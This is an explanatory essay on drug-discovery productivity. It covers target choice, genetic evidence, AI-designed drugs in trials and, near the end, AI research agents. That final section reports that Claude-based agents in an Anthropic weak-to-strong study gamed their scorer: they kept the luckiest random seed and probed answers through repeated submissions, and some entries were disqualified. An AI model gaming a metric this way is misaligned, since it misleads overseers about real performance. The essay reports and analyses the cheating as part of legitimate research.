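In 40% of the projects in the review that closed for lack of efficacy, the team said it had lacked either clear data linking the target to the disease or a well-validated animal model. Even in Phase IIb, the later and larger Phase II trials, over 40% of teams reported low confidence in their target. Projects with stronger evidence had failed less often. Only 27% of Phase II trials had failed when the team reported a known genetic link between the target and the disease in humans, and 18% of Phase IIb trials had failed when the team had started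 with a *biomarker* for efficacy, a measurement such as a blood test that shows early on whether a drug is working.

These percentages may make good evidence look more valuable than it was. Some of the trials may still have been running and could have failed later. A team that knows its drug has failed may also remember having doubted the target all along.

### The five Rs

AstraZeneca's new framework asked every team to justify its project under five headings:

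- **Right target:** how strong the evidence is that the target matters in the disease.
- **Right tissue:** whether enough of the drug reaches the part of the body where it has to act.
- **Right safety:** whether the effective dose is well below the harmful one.
- **Right patient:** which patients are most likely to respond.
- **Right commercial potential:** whether the drug would be worth having alongside existing treatments.

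The company added a sixth factor, the right culture, by which it meant rewarding teams for finding out the truth about a project, even if they then had to stop it.

Only the first heading in AstraZeneca's framework is about target choice. The next three are mostly about the tests a team runs and how closely they match what will happen in patients. In Drug Target Review's *The predictive validity crisis*, Raminderpal Singh and Jack Scannell interpret the whole framework as a way of raising predictive validity. AstraZeneca therefore changed both the starting candidates and the tests, the two things that improve results in Scannell and Bosley's model, so we can't separate the effects of the two changes using its record.

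By 2014, according to Krol, the company had far fewer projects in early development. Success rates had risen in preclinical work and Phase II and fallen in Phase I, as one would expect if teams had stopped advancing weak candidates. In 2018, the company's researchers reported that the share of candidate drugs that made it from nomination to the end of Phase III had risen from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016. That increase cuts the number of candidates needed for each success from 25 to about five.

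### What else could have raised the rate

Because the portfolio also shrank, the higher success rate doesn't by itself mean more drugs. Suppose a company has 100 candidates, four of which will succeed. If it drops 80 of the failures, its success rate rises from 4% to 20%, but it still gets only four drugs. That would be a real improvement, since the company saves the cost of 80 failures. It would also take good judgment, because dropping 80 candidates at random would leave the rate at about 4%. Scrip's *AstraZeneca's Pangalos On How He Turned Around R&D Productivity* reports that Mene Pangalos, who led the reform, was also spending less money, so a bigger budget doesn't explain the improvement.

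The mix of diseases could also have shifted towards easier ones, which would raise the overall success rate even if the company got no better at finding drugs for any of them.

The timing also makes it hard to attribute the 19% to the 2011 reform. Clinical trials take about six years on average, so few drugs nominated after the reform could have finished Phase III by 2016. The 19% must combine early stages under the new framework with late trials of drugs that the company had mostly chosen before it. AstraZeneca had also been doing worse than the industry average before 2011, and a company that reforms after an unusually bad period will often look better afterwards whatever it does.

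AstraZeneca employees who held shares in the company wrote both papers. The first came out while the company was fighting off a takeover by Pfizer, and good news about its research helped the argument that Pfizer was offering too little. BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018) credits the company for publishing its figures, but points out that they cover well-established targets and conventional kinds of drug, and says novel biology would be a more telling test. If AstraZeneca improved partly by working on targets that other companies had already proven, those companies had made the difficult choices about which targets to pursue.

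An industry-wide trend is a less likely explanation for AstraZeneca's improvement, because Pammolli and colleagues found no significant gain at any stage for established pharmaceutical companies between 2000–2009 and 2010–2013. AstraZeneca's record is probably good evidence that rewarding volume had made its choices worse and that stopping helped, but it is much weaker evidence that the new framework made success nearly five times as likely.

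### Genes as natural experiments

A larger body of evidence comes from human genetics, which lets researchers check a target before anyone has made a drug for it. A child inherits one of each parent's two copies of a gene at random, much as patients in a trial are randomly assigned to a treatment. A disease can't change the inherited gene later, so if the two are linked, the gene may be a cause of the disease but not a result of it. If people born with a less active version of a protein get a disease less often, a drug that blocks the protein may help too.

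PCSK9, a protein that affects cholesterol, is the standard example of a well-chosen target. People with overactive versions of it have very high cholesterol, while people with inactive versions have low cholesterol and fewer heart attacks. Companies made antibodies that block the protein and lower patients' cholesterol.

A genetic variant is an imperfect proxy for a drug. A variant acts from conception, whereas a patient may start taking a drug at 60, after most of the damage is done. Many variants also lie between genes, and researchers can misidentify the gene that a variant affects.

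*Mendelian* diseases result from a fault in a single gene. For common diseases, researchers use *genome-wide association studies*, which compare variants across the genome in people with and without the disease. They usually count an association as real only if the probability of seeing so strong a link by chance is below 5 in 100 million. At that threshold, about one in 20 studies that test a million independent variants will produce a false positive.

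Ordinary laboratory research uses a much looser standard. Suppose 100 of 20,000 proteins really affect a disease, and researchers test them all with experiments that detect 80% of the real ones and wrongly pass 5% of the others. They will find 80 real targets and 995 false ones. Hingorani and colleagues modelled the problem this way in *Improving the odds of drug development success through human genomics* (2019), and estimated that the industry's past success rate was only slightly better than if companies had picked targets and diseases at random. In their model, using genome-wide studies to choose targets would reverse the odds of late failure, because the studies apply a stricter threshold and can examine every possible target in one experiment.

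### Success with and without genetic support

Nelson and colleagues (2015), in *The support of human genetic evidence for approved drug indications*, tested the idea on real projects by checking whether each drug's target had a genetic link to the disease the drug was meant to treat. Among well-studied diseases, 2.0% of the mechanisms in preclinical research had such a link, compared with 8.2% of those behind approved drugs. The share would rise like this if projects without a link dropped out more often. Nelson and colleagues estimated that choosing genetically supported targets could double the success rate in clinical development.

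Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, repeated the analysis with much more genetic data. They used a commercial database to identify 29,476 target-disease pairs that companies had worked on since 2000, and compared these with 81,939 gene-trait pairs from genetic studies. A target-disease pair counted as supported if a gene-trait pair had the same gene and a closely similar trait, which was true of 2,166 target-disease pairs (7.3%).

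Pairs with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely as those without it to get from Phase I to the market. If 9% of unsupported projects succeed, about 23% of supported ones would, so most would still fail. The advantage was smallest in Phase I and greatest in the efficacy trials of Phases II and III. This fits the idea that genetics helps companies avoid targets that have little to do with the disease.

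The advantage varied by disease: it was more than twofold in 11 of the 17 disease areas, and more than threefold for disorders of the blood, metabolism, breathing and hormones. It also varied with the type of evidence. Support from a database of Mendelian diseases multiplied the success rate by 3.7, perhaps partly because researchers can be surer which gene is responsible. For association studies, the strength of the genetic effect made no significant difference, perhaps because a drug can block a protein almost completely even if the variant may barely change how much of it the body makes.

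Genetic support is much more useful for sorting existing projects than for choosing which gene to start with. Minikel and colleagues showed this for type 2 diabetes.

| Evidence linking the gene to diabetes | Genes | Targets of launched drugs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mendelian disease | 19 | 4 | 21% |
| Association studies before 2020 only | 217 | 1 | 0.46% |
| New association studies since 2020 | 645 | 2 | 0.31% |

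A company picking a gene at random from the two longer lists would have had less than a 1 in 200 chance of choosing the target of a launched drug. Some of the newer genes may still prove to be good targets, since nobody has had time to develop drugs for them. Others may need a drug that increases a protein's activity, which is often harder than blocking it.

### Could the advantage be an illusion?

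All these analyses are retrospective. *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics*, a review, points out that neither Nelson's study nor a 2019 follow-up selected projects motivated by genetic evidence. According to the review, it is unclear how much such evidence will help companies that use it to choose targets in advance.

Minikel and colleagues found that researchers had discovered most of the genetic support after the projects began. This makes the result more convincing in one respect, because companies could not have given those projects extra money or patience based on evidence they did not have.

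Disease area is a more serious concern, because areas with more genetic support also had higher success rates overall. Some of the 2.6-fold advantage might therefore be due to the diseases themselves, but the advantage also appeared within nearly all the areas. Minikel and colleagues then examined 1,147 targets that had reached human trials and had a genetic link to at least one disease. For drugs aimed at these targets, the odds of reaching a later stage were 82% higher in diseases with genetic support than in diseases without it. That gap can't easily be explained by some proteins being better drug targets in general.

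The association data could also be partly circular. A machine-learning model trained on genes already known to cause disease assigned many of the variants to genes. If some of those known genes became well known because drugs against them worked, the model would tend to find support for successful drugs. The Mendelian data do not depend on this model, and they show a larger effect.

### What better targets would save

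King, Davis and Degner (2019), in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved*, cite a prediction, based on Nelson's estimate, that raising the share of drugs in development with genetic support from 15% to 50% would cut the direct research cost per launched drug by 22%, give or take 13 percentage points. If supported projects succeed twice as often as unsupported ones, this change raises the average success rate from 1.15 to 1.5 times the unsupported rate, so each success costs about 23% less.

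A 22% saving would undo about three years of Eroom's law. The larger estimate from 2024 leaves more room for improvement, since only 4.8% of the pairs in active clinical development in that data had genetic support. If every project had such support, and supported projects were 2.6 times as likely to succeed as unsupported ones, the average success rate would be about 2.4 times as high, which would undo about 11 years of the decline. These figures assume that supported projects cost the same as others and that their past advantage would hold for new projects. Even then, most of the 80-fold rise in costs would remain.

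Companies had barely begun to use this evidence. Active pairs had genetic support only slightly more often than abandoned ones (4.8% against 4.2%), a difference that could be chance. Even for the 1,147 targets with a genetically supported disease, companies had tried 17 unsupported diseases for every supported one. *Translating genome-wide association studies at multiple scales*, a 2026 review, reports that about 60% of the drugs approved in the decade before 2022 had human genetic support. This share is probably so much higher because it is based on looser rules about what counts as support and on approved drugs instead of pairs in development.

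### How long genomics took to improve judgment

Genomics at first made choosing targets harder because it gave companies long lists of unproven genes, as in GSK's antibacterial programme. It later helped researchers rank human genes as targets. Once reading DNA became cheap enough, they could compare the DNA of hundreds of thousands of people with their medical records. One of the databases that Minikel and colleagues used covers 394,841 people.

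Higher throughput therefore improved judgment eventually, when researchers used it to measure disease in people, which is the outcome drug companies care about. The genetic studies also needed many volunteers, good medical records and a strict statistical threshold, none of which cheap sequencing provided.

Researchers had a draft of the human genome by 2001. Large association studies began to produce results around 2007, but many scientists doubted their value for drug research because most of the effects were small. Nelson and colleagues published their estimate in 2015, so it took about 14 years from the draft to show on a large scale that researchers could use genetics to distinguish better targets from worse ones.

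New medicines take longer still. For projects that genetic evidence did motivate, Minikel and colleagues cite average delays of 13 years from the genetic discovery to the first trial and 21 years to approval. On that schedule, discoveries from 2007 would lead to first trials around 2020 and approvals around 2028, more than 25 years after the draft genome. Most known associations are much newer, so their effect on approvals might not appear until about 2040.

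This estimate could be wrong in either direction. The averages come mainly from Mendelian diseases and include only projects that have reached the stage in question, which leaves out the slowest ones. But companies now have better tools and more reason to look. The first PCSK9 drugs reached the market in 2015, 12 years after researchers linked the gene to high cholesterol, although the review of Mendelian randomization calls that case an outlier.

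### Why so many trials use the same targets

Companies also choose targets by looking at what has already been tested. In *The Clinical Trials Puzzle*, Vasan, Morselli Gysi and Barabási (2023) collected the records of 356,403 clinical trials from 1975 to 2020. They report that over 96% involved targets that earlier trials had tested, and that trials had covered only 12% of human proteins. They estimate that testing every protein a drug could plausibly act on would take 170 years at the current pace.

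The 96% is less striking than it looks. Many of the trials did not test drugs, and the main analysis covers 110,519 drug trials involving 2,726 proteins. Each protein can be new only once, so at most about 2.5% of these trials could have tested a new one. Half the trials used only drugs that were already approved, often to try them in another disease. The protein count also includes some proteins that process drugs in the body. Four of these appear in 66% of the trials, though no company chose them as a way to treat a disease. Vasan and colleagues say their findings hold when they count only intended targets.

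The share of new drugs with new targets is a better measure. Of 339 drugs that first entered trials between 2011 and 2020, 88 acted on proteins that no earlier drug had targeted. Vasan and colleagues describe the years since 2001 as a "drug discovery winter", because fewer new drugs and targets entered trials than in the 1990s. However, 339 drugs in ten years is implausibly few, because the FDA alone approved dozens of new drugs a year by the end of that decade, and most drugs that enter trials fail. The database probably omits many experimental drugs, and the newest are the most likely to be missing.

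Other evidence still points to crowding. L.E.K. Consulting's *Is biopharma doing enough to advance novel targets* (2026) counts about 10,000 drugs with known targets in development at the end of 2024 and concludes that the industry appears to have leaned towards known targets. Vasan and colleagues calculate that the odds of attracting a new drug are eight times as high for a protein that ten drugs already target as for one that no drug targets. *A Drug-Centric View of Drug Development* agrees that successful drugs attract more and more studies but says that follow-on drugs are less common than people believe.

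Repeating a target can be a sensible precaution, since an earlier success has shown that the protein matters. A known target can also be useful in a new disease. *Disease coverage of human genome-wide association studies and pharmaceutical research and development* reports that approved drugs act on the glucocorticoid receptor, a protein that responds to steroid hormones, in about 111 diseases. A trial in another disease would still count as repeating an old target, even though nobody knew whether it would work.

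Companies may still have chosen the wrong way to reduce risk. In Vivo's *Know Thy R&D Enemy* reports that they cut back sharply on novel targets, but that other choices affected risk more. Biologics with novel mechanisms failed less often than small molecules with established ones. Companies can also reduce risk without copying a competitor by choosing targets with genetic support. Of the 1,147 tested targets with a genetic link to some disease, companies had tried only 373 against any of their linked diseases. The other 774 are familiar proteins with a promising but untested use.

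Caution by individual companies can be wasteful for the industry as a whole. Competitors can cheaply copy a target that works, so each company has a reason to wait for another to test a new one first. When many companies pursue the same target, as they did with amyloid in Alzheimer's disease, they can also all be wrong at once.

Testing a wider range of proteins wouldn't necessarily produce more drugs. Vasan and colleagues simulated a strategy that favours untested proteins close to tested ones in the network of protein interactions. It reached 4,055 targets, compared with 1,121 under current habits. They checked its suggestions for three diseases and found that about 70% were on a list of proteins that drugs can act on, but that doesn't mean acting on them would help a patient. Barabási founded companies that use network-based methods in health.

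### Drugs that act on several targets

All this evidence rests on the assumption that a drug should have one well-chosen target, which Scannell and his co-authors questioned in 2012. Finding a molecule that binds tightly to a single target may be the wrong aim if single proteins influence disease less than researchers suppose, or if drugs rarely act on just one protein. Penicillin, for instance, was effective partly because it blocked several bacterial proteins.

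Databases show that one drug can affect many proteins. A single 2015 paper listed 306 proteins affected by fostamatinib, which the FDA approved three years later. Minikel and colleagues repeated their analysis using only drugs with one recorded target and got very similar results, so the advantage of genetic support did not come from drugs with several known targets. But a recorded target is usually the one researchers were looking for, and a drug may have others that nobody has noticed. The analysis shows that some targets are more likely than others to lead to successful drugs, but it left out every project without a known human target. It therefore can't show whether a team with a good target does better than one that starts from a useful effect in an animal, as James Black's colleagues did.

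Genetic support also seems to matter less for drugs that relieve symptoms. Drugs for pain, mood and inflammation often work in many diseases without acting on their causes. Minikel and colleagues found that genetic support gave a smaller advantage in areas where targets had many different uses. A company that required genetic evidence might have rejected some useful painkillers.

Choosing a single target works best when one gene clearly causes the disease. Singh and Scannell's example is Vertex, a company that developed drugs for cystic fibrosis, which results from a faulty channel that carries chloride through cell membranes. Vertex could test whether a compound restored the channel in cells taken from patients. The same channel controls the salt in sweat, so a sweat test showed within days whether the drug was working in a person, and the result predicted later improvements in the lungs.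 By picking a disease with a known cause, which Scannell calls "problem choice", Vertex got both a good target and accurate tests. Many common diseases have no such single cause.

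## Drugs designed with AI in clinical trials

AI has sped up the early stages of drug discovery. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reports that Insilico Medicine, which designs drugs with AI, nominated 22 candidates for preclinical work, taking 12 to 18 months per project instead of the usual 2.5 to four years. In Technology Networks' *Where AI Fits in the Future of Drug Development*, Jean-Philippe Vert, who runs the AI company Bioptimus, said that companies now do in less than two years what used to take five to seven, and that saving time has been AI's biggest effect so far. High-throughput screening also saved time, so these figures don't show whether the new drugs are more likely to help patients. Enough of the drugs have now reached human trials to give a rough first answer.

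### What companies use AI for

Companies call a drug "AI-discovered" when software did any of several different jobs. Software can design a molecule to fit a target that researchers have already chosen, which is execution because the researchers made the main decision. It can also propose the target, or predict how patients will respond to a drug before a company pays for the trial. These two uses bear on judgment because they affect what a company works on and when it stops.

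Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, describes a set of drug programmes whose use of AI was verified by IQVIA, a company that runs clinical trials and sells health data. The largest share used AI to design a molecule, typically for a known target. A smaller share used it to find the target, and a handful used it for both. Fewer used it to choose which disease or patients to treat.

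Investment follows the same pattern. Emirates 24|7's *Can AI predict drug trial failures before they happen?* cites a finding by the consultancy McKinsey that investment in AI drug discovery more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, to $8.4 billion. Investors favored areas where the technology already works well, particularly molecule design, over the main bottlenecks, such as proving that a drug works. That is a sensible way to invest in a new tool, but it resembles the brute-force bias that Scannell and his co-authors described in 2012.

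### Success rates so far

Jayatunga and co-authors published an early count of results in 2024. *2026 Healthcare Outlook* (Wright, DeGagne and colleagues, 2025), a report for the investment data company PitchBook, summarises their findings. Drugs from biotechnology companies built around AI had succeeded in 80 to 90% of Phase I trials, compared with an industry average of 40 to 65%. In Phase II their success rate was 40%, but only ten drugs had got that far.

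Four successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 12% to 74%. If the true rate were 29%, the industry average that Wright and colleagues use in their forecast, ten drugs would produce four or more successes about a third of the time.

Wright and colleagues describe the 40% success rate in Phase II as in line with historical averages, but in their forecast they count it as an improvement on 29%. Combined with a rise in Phase I success from 52% to 80%, this improvement raises the chance that a drug entering human trials wins approval from 7.9% to 17.7%. If only Phase I success improved, the chance would rise to about 12%.

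PYMNTS reports a newer, more favorable figure of 45% for drugs from AI-focused biotechnology companies that advance from Phase II, against 29% across the industry, and adds that the clinical data are limited. Researchers would need results from nearly 70 Phase II trials to reliably distinguish a true rate of 45% from one of 29%. The comparison is also between small, recently founded companies and the whole industry. The 29% matches the figure that Wright and colleagues took from data for 2011 to 2020, so it may also describe an earlier period than the 45%.

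IQVIA's comparison is fairer because the programmes with and without AI are all at small companies. Roland reports that over the latest three years, 75% of the AI programmes succeeded in Phase I, substantially more than those without AI. In Phase II the two groups did about equally well, and too few AI programmes had reached Phase III to compare. He warns that the AI group is relatively small. Both sets of figures could be right if small companies without AI also now get about 45% of their drugs through Phase II.

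As Roland points out, the Phase I advantage would be worthless if the extra drugs failed in Phase II. They apparently don't, but the gain mostly saves money in the cheaper stages. At the industry success rates in Wright and colleagues' forecast, a company has to start about 12.6 drugs in Phase I, and 6.5 in Phase II, for each approval. Raising the Phase I rate to 75% would reduce the Phase I starts to 8.7, but the company would still need 6.5 drugs in Phase II.

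Minikel and colleagues found that genetic support for a target helped least in Phase I and most in the later efficacy trials. This casts doubt on Wright and colleagues' suggestion that the AI programmes' high Phase I success rate may reflect better choice of targets. The AI programmes' advantage is largest in Phase I and smallest in the efficacy trials, as one would expect if software were producing safer molecules with better drug properties for targets of ordinary quality.

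Faster discovery has not yet shortened drug development as a whole either. Roland reports that development times across the industry grew in 2025 and matched the longest of the past decade. Trials took longer, partly because of slow enrolment, and companies left longer gaps between them. Industry-wide success rates did not change.

### Which drugs count as AI-discovered?

The number of AI-designed drugs in each trial phase depends heavily on the definition of "AI-designed". In March 2026, S&P Global reported that no drug discovered with AI support had got past Phase II. By then Takeda had announced Phase III results for zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug that BioSpace's *Takeda's AI-designed pill bests BMS' Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* describes as designed with AI. Insilico calls a trial that began in September 2026 the world's first Phase III trial of a drug driven by "generative"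 AI. The claim depends on the word "generative", since zasocitinib had already reached Phase III.

Some analysts classify whole companies as AI or non-AI, while IQVIA checks each programme, which is more precise. Even then, the comparison group includes drugs developed with software. Scannell told Lubroth that drug researchers have long used earlier generations of similar tools. If software helped develop nearly every modern drug, comparing "AI" with "non-AI" drugs will understate what software contributes.

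The choice of targets could bias the comparison in the other direction. Drugs aimed at known targets are less likely to fail, whoever designs the molecule. If the AI programmes choose known targets more often than their peers do, they should succeed more often in Phase II even if the software adds nothing, so a success rate that only matched their peers' would be slightly disappointing.

Companies also drop drugs because they run out of money or change strategy. If two of the six unsuccessful drugs in the 2024 count had stopped for such reasons, leaving them out would raise the Phase II success rate from 40% to 50%. But an analyst who accepts every company's stated reason will miss some real failures, since companies are more comfortable announcing a change of strategy than admitting that a drug didn't work.

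### Zasocitinib: a new molecule for a proven target

Zasocitinib treats psoriasis, an immune disease that causes scaly patches on the skin, by blocking TYK2, an enzyme involved in inflammation. Takeda bought the drug from Nimbus Therapeutics for $4 billion upfront. Bristol Myers Squibb had already developed Sotyktu, the first drug in its class according to Chu in *Takeda's zasocitinib bests Sotyktu in phase III psoriasis trial*. Zasocitinib therefore acts on a target that another company's drug has shown to matter in patients.

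The clinical results are good. Fierce Biotech's *Takeda's zasocitinib proves 'top-notch' for difficult-to-treat psoriasis in phase 3 update* covers two Phase III trials with 1,801 patients in total. After 16 weeks, scalp psoriasis had cleared or almost cleared in 77% and 74% of patients on zasocitinib, compared with 7% and 13% on a placebo and 42% and 30% on Otezla, an established pill.

Takeda then compared zasocitinib with Sotyktu in a separate trial. BioSpace reports that more than 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin at 16 weeks, over 2.5 times the share on Sotyktu. This implies that the share on Sotyktu was roughly 14% or less.

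Takeda has since announced that the FDA accepted its zasocitinib application for priority review, with a decision due in the first quarter of 2027. As of early October 2026, the drug has not been approved.

Zasocitinib is good evidence that work on the molecule alone can benefit patients. The two drugs block the same enzyme but bind to it slightly differently, and Fierce Biotech reports that zasocitinib keeps blocking the relevant immune signals for 24 hours. If the results hold up, zasocitinib will also have passed the "better than the Beatles" test against at least two existing pills.

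The psoriasis result doesn't show that AI can choose targets. Psoriasis is also relatively easy to develop drugs for, because doctors can see within weeks whether the skin has cleared. No trial can show what Nimbus's chemists would have made without the software.

### Rentosertib: a target proposed by AI

Insilico Medicine's drug rentosertib is a harder test. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease of unknown cause that progressively scars the lungs. The company says in *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib, Its AI-Empowered TNIK Inhibitor* (2026) that one of its programs identified the protein TNIK as a target and another generated the molecule. Zuojun Xu, who leads the Phase III trial, says that nobody had previously linked TNIK to fibrosis.

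Singh (2026) reports in *AI in drug discovery* that Insilico took 18 months to get from the target to a preclinical candidate, compared with three to four years by traditional methods. If a whole project takes 12 to 15 years, the time saved shortens it by between a tenth and a fifth.

The company then tested the drug in a Phase IIa trial of 71 patients in China. The main sign of efficacy was forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a deep breath. Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* reports that after 12 weeks, patients on 60 mg once a day had gained an average of 98.4 millilitres, while those on a placebo had lost 20.3. Existing drugs can slow the disease but generally don't stop or reverse it, so a gain would be remarkable.

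The result could also be partly luck. The 71 patients were split between a placebo and more than one dose, so each group was small enough that a few unusual patients can change its average a lot. Twelve weeks is also short for a disease that patients live with for years.

The Phase III trial addresses both problems. It is due to enrol 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres, treat them for 52 weeks and compare how fast their lung capacity declines. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first dose in September. Xu expects approval to take three to four years from the start of Phase III if all goes well, which means 2029 or 2030. Until the results are available, rentosertib shows only that software can propose a target good enough to justify a large trial. Researchers have proposed many such targets without AI, and most of the resulting drugs failed.

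### Other attempts

Some AI drug programmes have already failed. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, cites VRG50635, a candidate that Verge Genomics identified with AI for the nerve disease ALS. It did not get beyond an early trial. In their 2025 paper on rentosertib's Phase IIa results, Insilico's researchers and their co-authors acknowledged that AI-discovered drugs had failed in Phase II about as often as others (quoted by IntuitionLabs).

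A cancer vaccine from Moderna and Merck is a more encouraging case. Primack and Rychlewski (2026) explain in *AI is not yet driving drug development* that the companies use AI to choose targets in each patient's tumour and combine the vaccine with an existing medicine. The AI's choices therefore directly affect each patient's treatment. The vaccine has since succeeded in a late-stage melanoma trial.

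However, the choice was narrower than the one facing a company that wants to treat fibrosis. People had already decided which disease to treat and how a vaccine might help, so the software only had to rank the features of one tumour. The success of the whole treatment also doesn't show how much the ranking contributed. Measuring that would require comparing vaccines whose targets were chosen by different methods.

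### Predicting trial results

Software that could predict which drugs will work in people would improve the tests themselves. Drug companies spend about $140 billion a year on human trials, and regulators approve around 12% of the candidates. Francisco Beca, chief medical officer of QuantHealth, which simulates clinical trials, told Emirates 24|7 that the industry should ask how to run fewer trials that will fail.

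BioinvestGPT, a start-up in Copenhagen, predicts trial results by simulating patients who meet a trial's entry criteria and modelling the drug's effect on them. In July 2026 it gave Reuters its forecasts for several prominent trials before anyone knew the results. So far it has been right about five of six. It correctly predicted that del-desiran, a Novartis drug for a rare muscular dystrophy, would show no significant benefit, although Novartis's chief executive had predicted peak sales of $5 billion a year.

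Five correct predictions out of six is a promising score but weak evidence. Coin tosses would do at least that well about 11% of the time, and predicting disappointment every time would have got four right, since four of the six drugs disappointed. BioinvestGPT's one mistake was to predict success for pelacarsen, another Novartis drug.

The method of checking BioinvestGPT's forecasts is better than the sample. The companies ran their trials regardless of its predictions, so anyone can see whether it predicted failure for a drug that worked, which is rarely possible with a laboratory test. A few dozen more forecasts, on trials that someone else selected, would give a useful estimate of its predictive validity. That estimate would apply only to drugs that had already reached late trials, and might not hold for the much larger number of compounds in the laboratory.

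Drug companies are only beginning to use such simulations, or "dipping their toes" in, as Alex Devereson, a partner at McKinsey, puts it. Tyrone Lam of GATC Health, which sells prediction software, said in BioSpace's *With tech backing, AI biotechs force biopharma into 'fail-fast' drug development* that AI's job "can't just be about discovering more molecules faster". He wants companies to use it to find out earlier which drugs will fail. His company has an obvious interest in selling more of this software, but many of AI's critics agree with him about what the problem is.

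### Wrong answers per second

A 2026 paper in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* calls AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited", as Primack and Rychlewski report. It found that AI has become good at identifying drug candidates but has done little to prove that they will work in humans.

Scannell blames the data as much as the software. He told Lubroth that training an AI system on results from bad laboratory models just raises "the number of wrong answers you can generate per second". At best, he says, a company that picks its assay for convenience tests more virtual compounds against a good computer model of irrelevant cells. He adds that performance in biology often depends more on data than on algorithms, and that new data are slow to produce.

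He thinks the best approach combines quality and quantity. Researchers would first find an assay that captures the right biology, then use AI to get more out of it. He is enthusiastic about companies that start from human data, and names several. He advises three of them, so he has an interest in that approach, although his mathematical model with Bosley also supports combining quality and quantity.

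Others expect AI to improve the tests directly. In *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?*, a summary of the 2024 count for Boston Consulting Group, Jayanth argues that results in Phases II and III could still improve because many companies are using AI to understand the causes of disease and check their targets. The investor Robert Nelsen told Primack and Rychlewski that AI will "fundamentally disrupt the industry" once researchers have more data on cells and populations. But Derek Lowe, who writes about the drug industry, says nobody yet knows how to clean up the existing cell data for machine learning, or whether it can be done.

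The disagreement is largely about whether good data will arrive, and the clinical results so far can't resolve it. Most of the drugs counted come from molecule design, so their ordinary Phase II results are weak evidence about software that chooses targets or predicts outcomes. The drug companies' contracts suggest that they are cautious. Singh reports that in several partnerships announced in 2025 at more than $5 billion each, drug companies paid only 2% of that upfront. The rest depends on drugs succeeding later.

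The gains may also take time. Scannell borrows an analogy from the writer David Shaywitz. When American factories first adopted electricity, they replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the old belts and shafts. Productivity hardly changed at first, then rose over the next 20 or 30 years as owners rebuilt their factories around smaller motors at each workstation. Scannell suspects that many "AI-native" drug companies are still at the stage of the single large motor. Similarly, cheap genetic sequencing took well over a decade to improve the choice of drug targets.

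### More candidates than trials can test

Ruxandra Teslo, who writes about biotechnology and clinical trials, worries that AI will produce more hypotheses than trials can test. Scannell also expects "traffic jams" if AI speeds up only some steps, and thinks the people who control the remaining bottlenecks may collect most of the profit. He suspects something like this has happened in cancer research, where so many drug candidates compete for a limited number of targets that failure rates have arguably risen.

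AI could relieve the bottleneck by making trials easier to run. Bijan Salehizadeh, a healthcare investor, doubts that it will do so soon. He told Primack and Rychlewski that he expects companies to use it for statistics and regulatory paperwork, while the large costs come from opening hundreds of trial sites, enrolling patients and monitoring the data.

Choosing the right candidates matters more when there are more of them than trials can take. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is room for 100 Phase II trials a year and that 29% of candidates would succeed. If there are 100 candidates, all of them enter trials and 29 succeed. If AI triples the number of candidates without changing their quality, and companies pick 100 of the 300 at random, 29 still succeed. If companies instead pick the top 100 using a test whose correlation with success in patients is 0.3, about 41 succeed under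 the bell-curve assumptions of Scannell and Bosley's model. With a correlation of 0.6, the model gives about 54.

The larger pool therefore helps if companies have some way to tell which candidates are better. The example favors AI in one respect, because it assumes that the extra 200 candidates are as good as the original 100.

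## AI research agents: speed against the quality of choices and results

Drug developers wait years to learn whether a candidate works in people, while researchers who study AI models can often score an idea within an hour. An AI research agent can then move on to the next idea immediately. In 2026, several groups measured how much work such agents do and how good the results are. The agents did best where people had already chosen the problem and how to score it.

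### One problem with one score

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave its agents a problem called *weak-to-strong supervision*. A strong AI model has to learn a task from a weaker one that makes many mistakes, much as people may one day have to train systems more capable than themselves. A method scores 0 if the strong model does no better than the weaker one, and 1 if it does as well as it would have if trained on correct answers.

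In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents work on predicting which of two chat responses people preferred. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

People had done some of the thinking beforehand by picking a problem that a computer could score and giving each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Another team of nine agents, without those directions, soon settled on similar ideas. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), that team scored almost three times the human baseline, which means a little under 0.7.

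The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and some exploited this. One trick was to train a model with many random seeds and keep the one that happened to score best. Another was to change a single answer and see whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught cheating, but none of the researchers had predicted the tricks.

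A harder test applied the methods to other domains. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, still about double the human baseline for code. The runner-up scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened results on code.

Anthropic also tested one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using its production training system. The result improved by half a point, which was within random variation. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical report calls it one of the top-performing ideas and lists it with an earlier score of 0.78. The method that scored 0.97 may therefore never have been tested on the production system.

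The failure resembles that of a compound that does well in a binding assay but has no effect in an animal. It is weak evidence, though, because Anthropic tried only one method. That method depends on the larger model's own opinions, and Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of extracting them was too simple.

Anthropic suggests that a large enough volume of ideas might make up for a lack of "research taste". Scannell and Bosley's model supports this when the test used to judge the ideas is accurate. Here the score accurately measured performance on the chat data but was apparently a poorer guide to performance in a production model.

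### Ten faults in AI models

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents ten known faults of AI models to correct, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and complying with disguised harmful requests. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had to find ways to train a small model to behave better.

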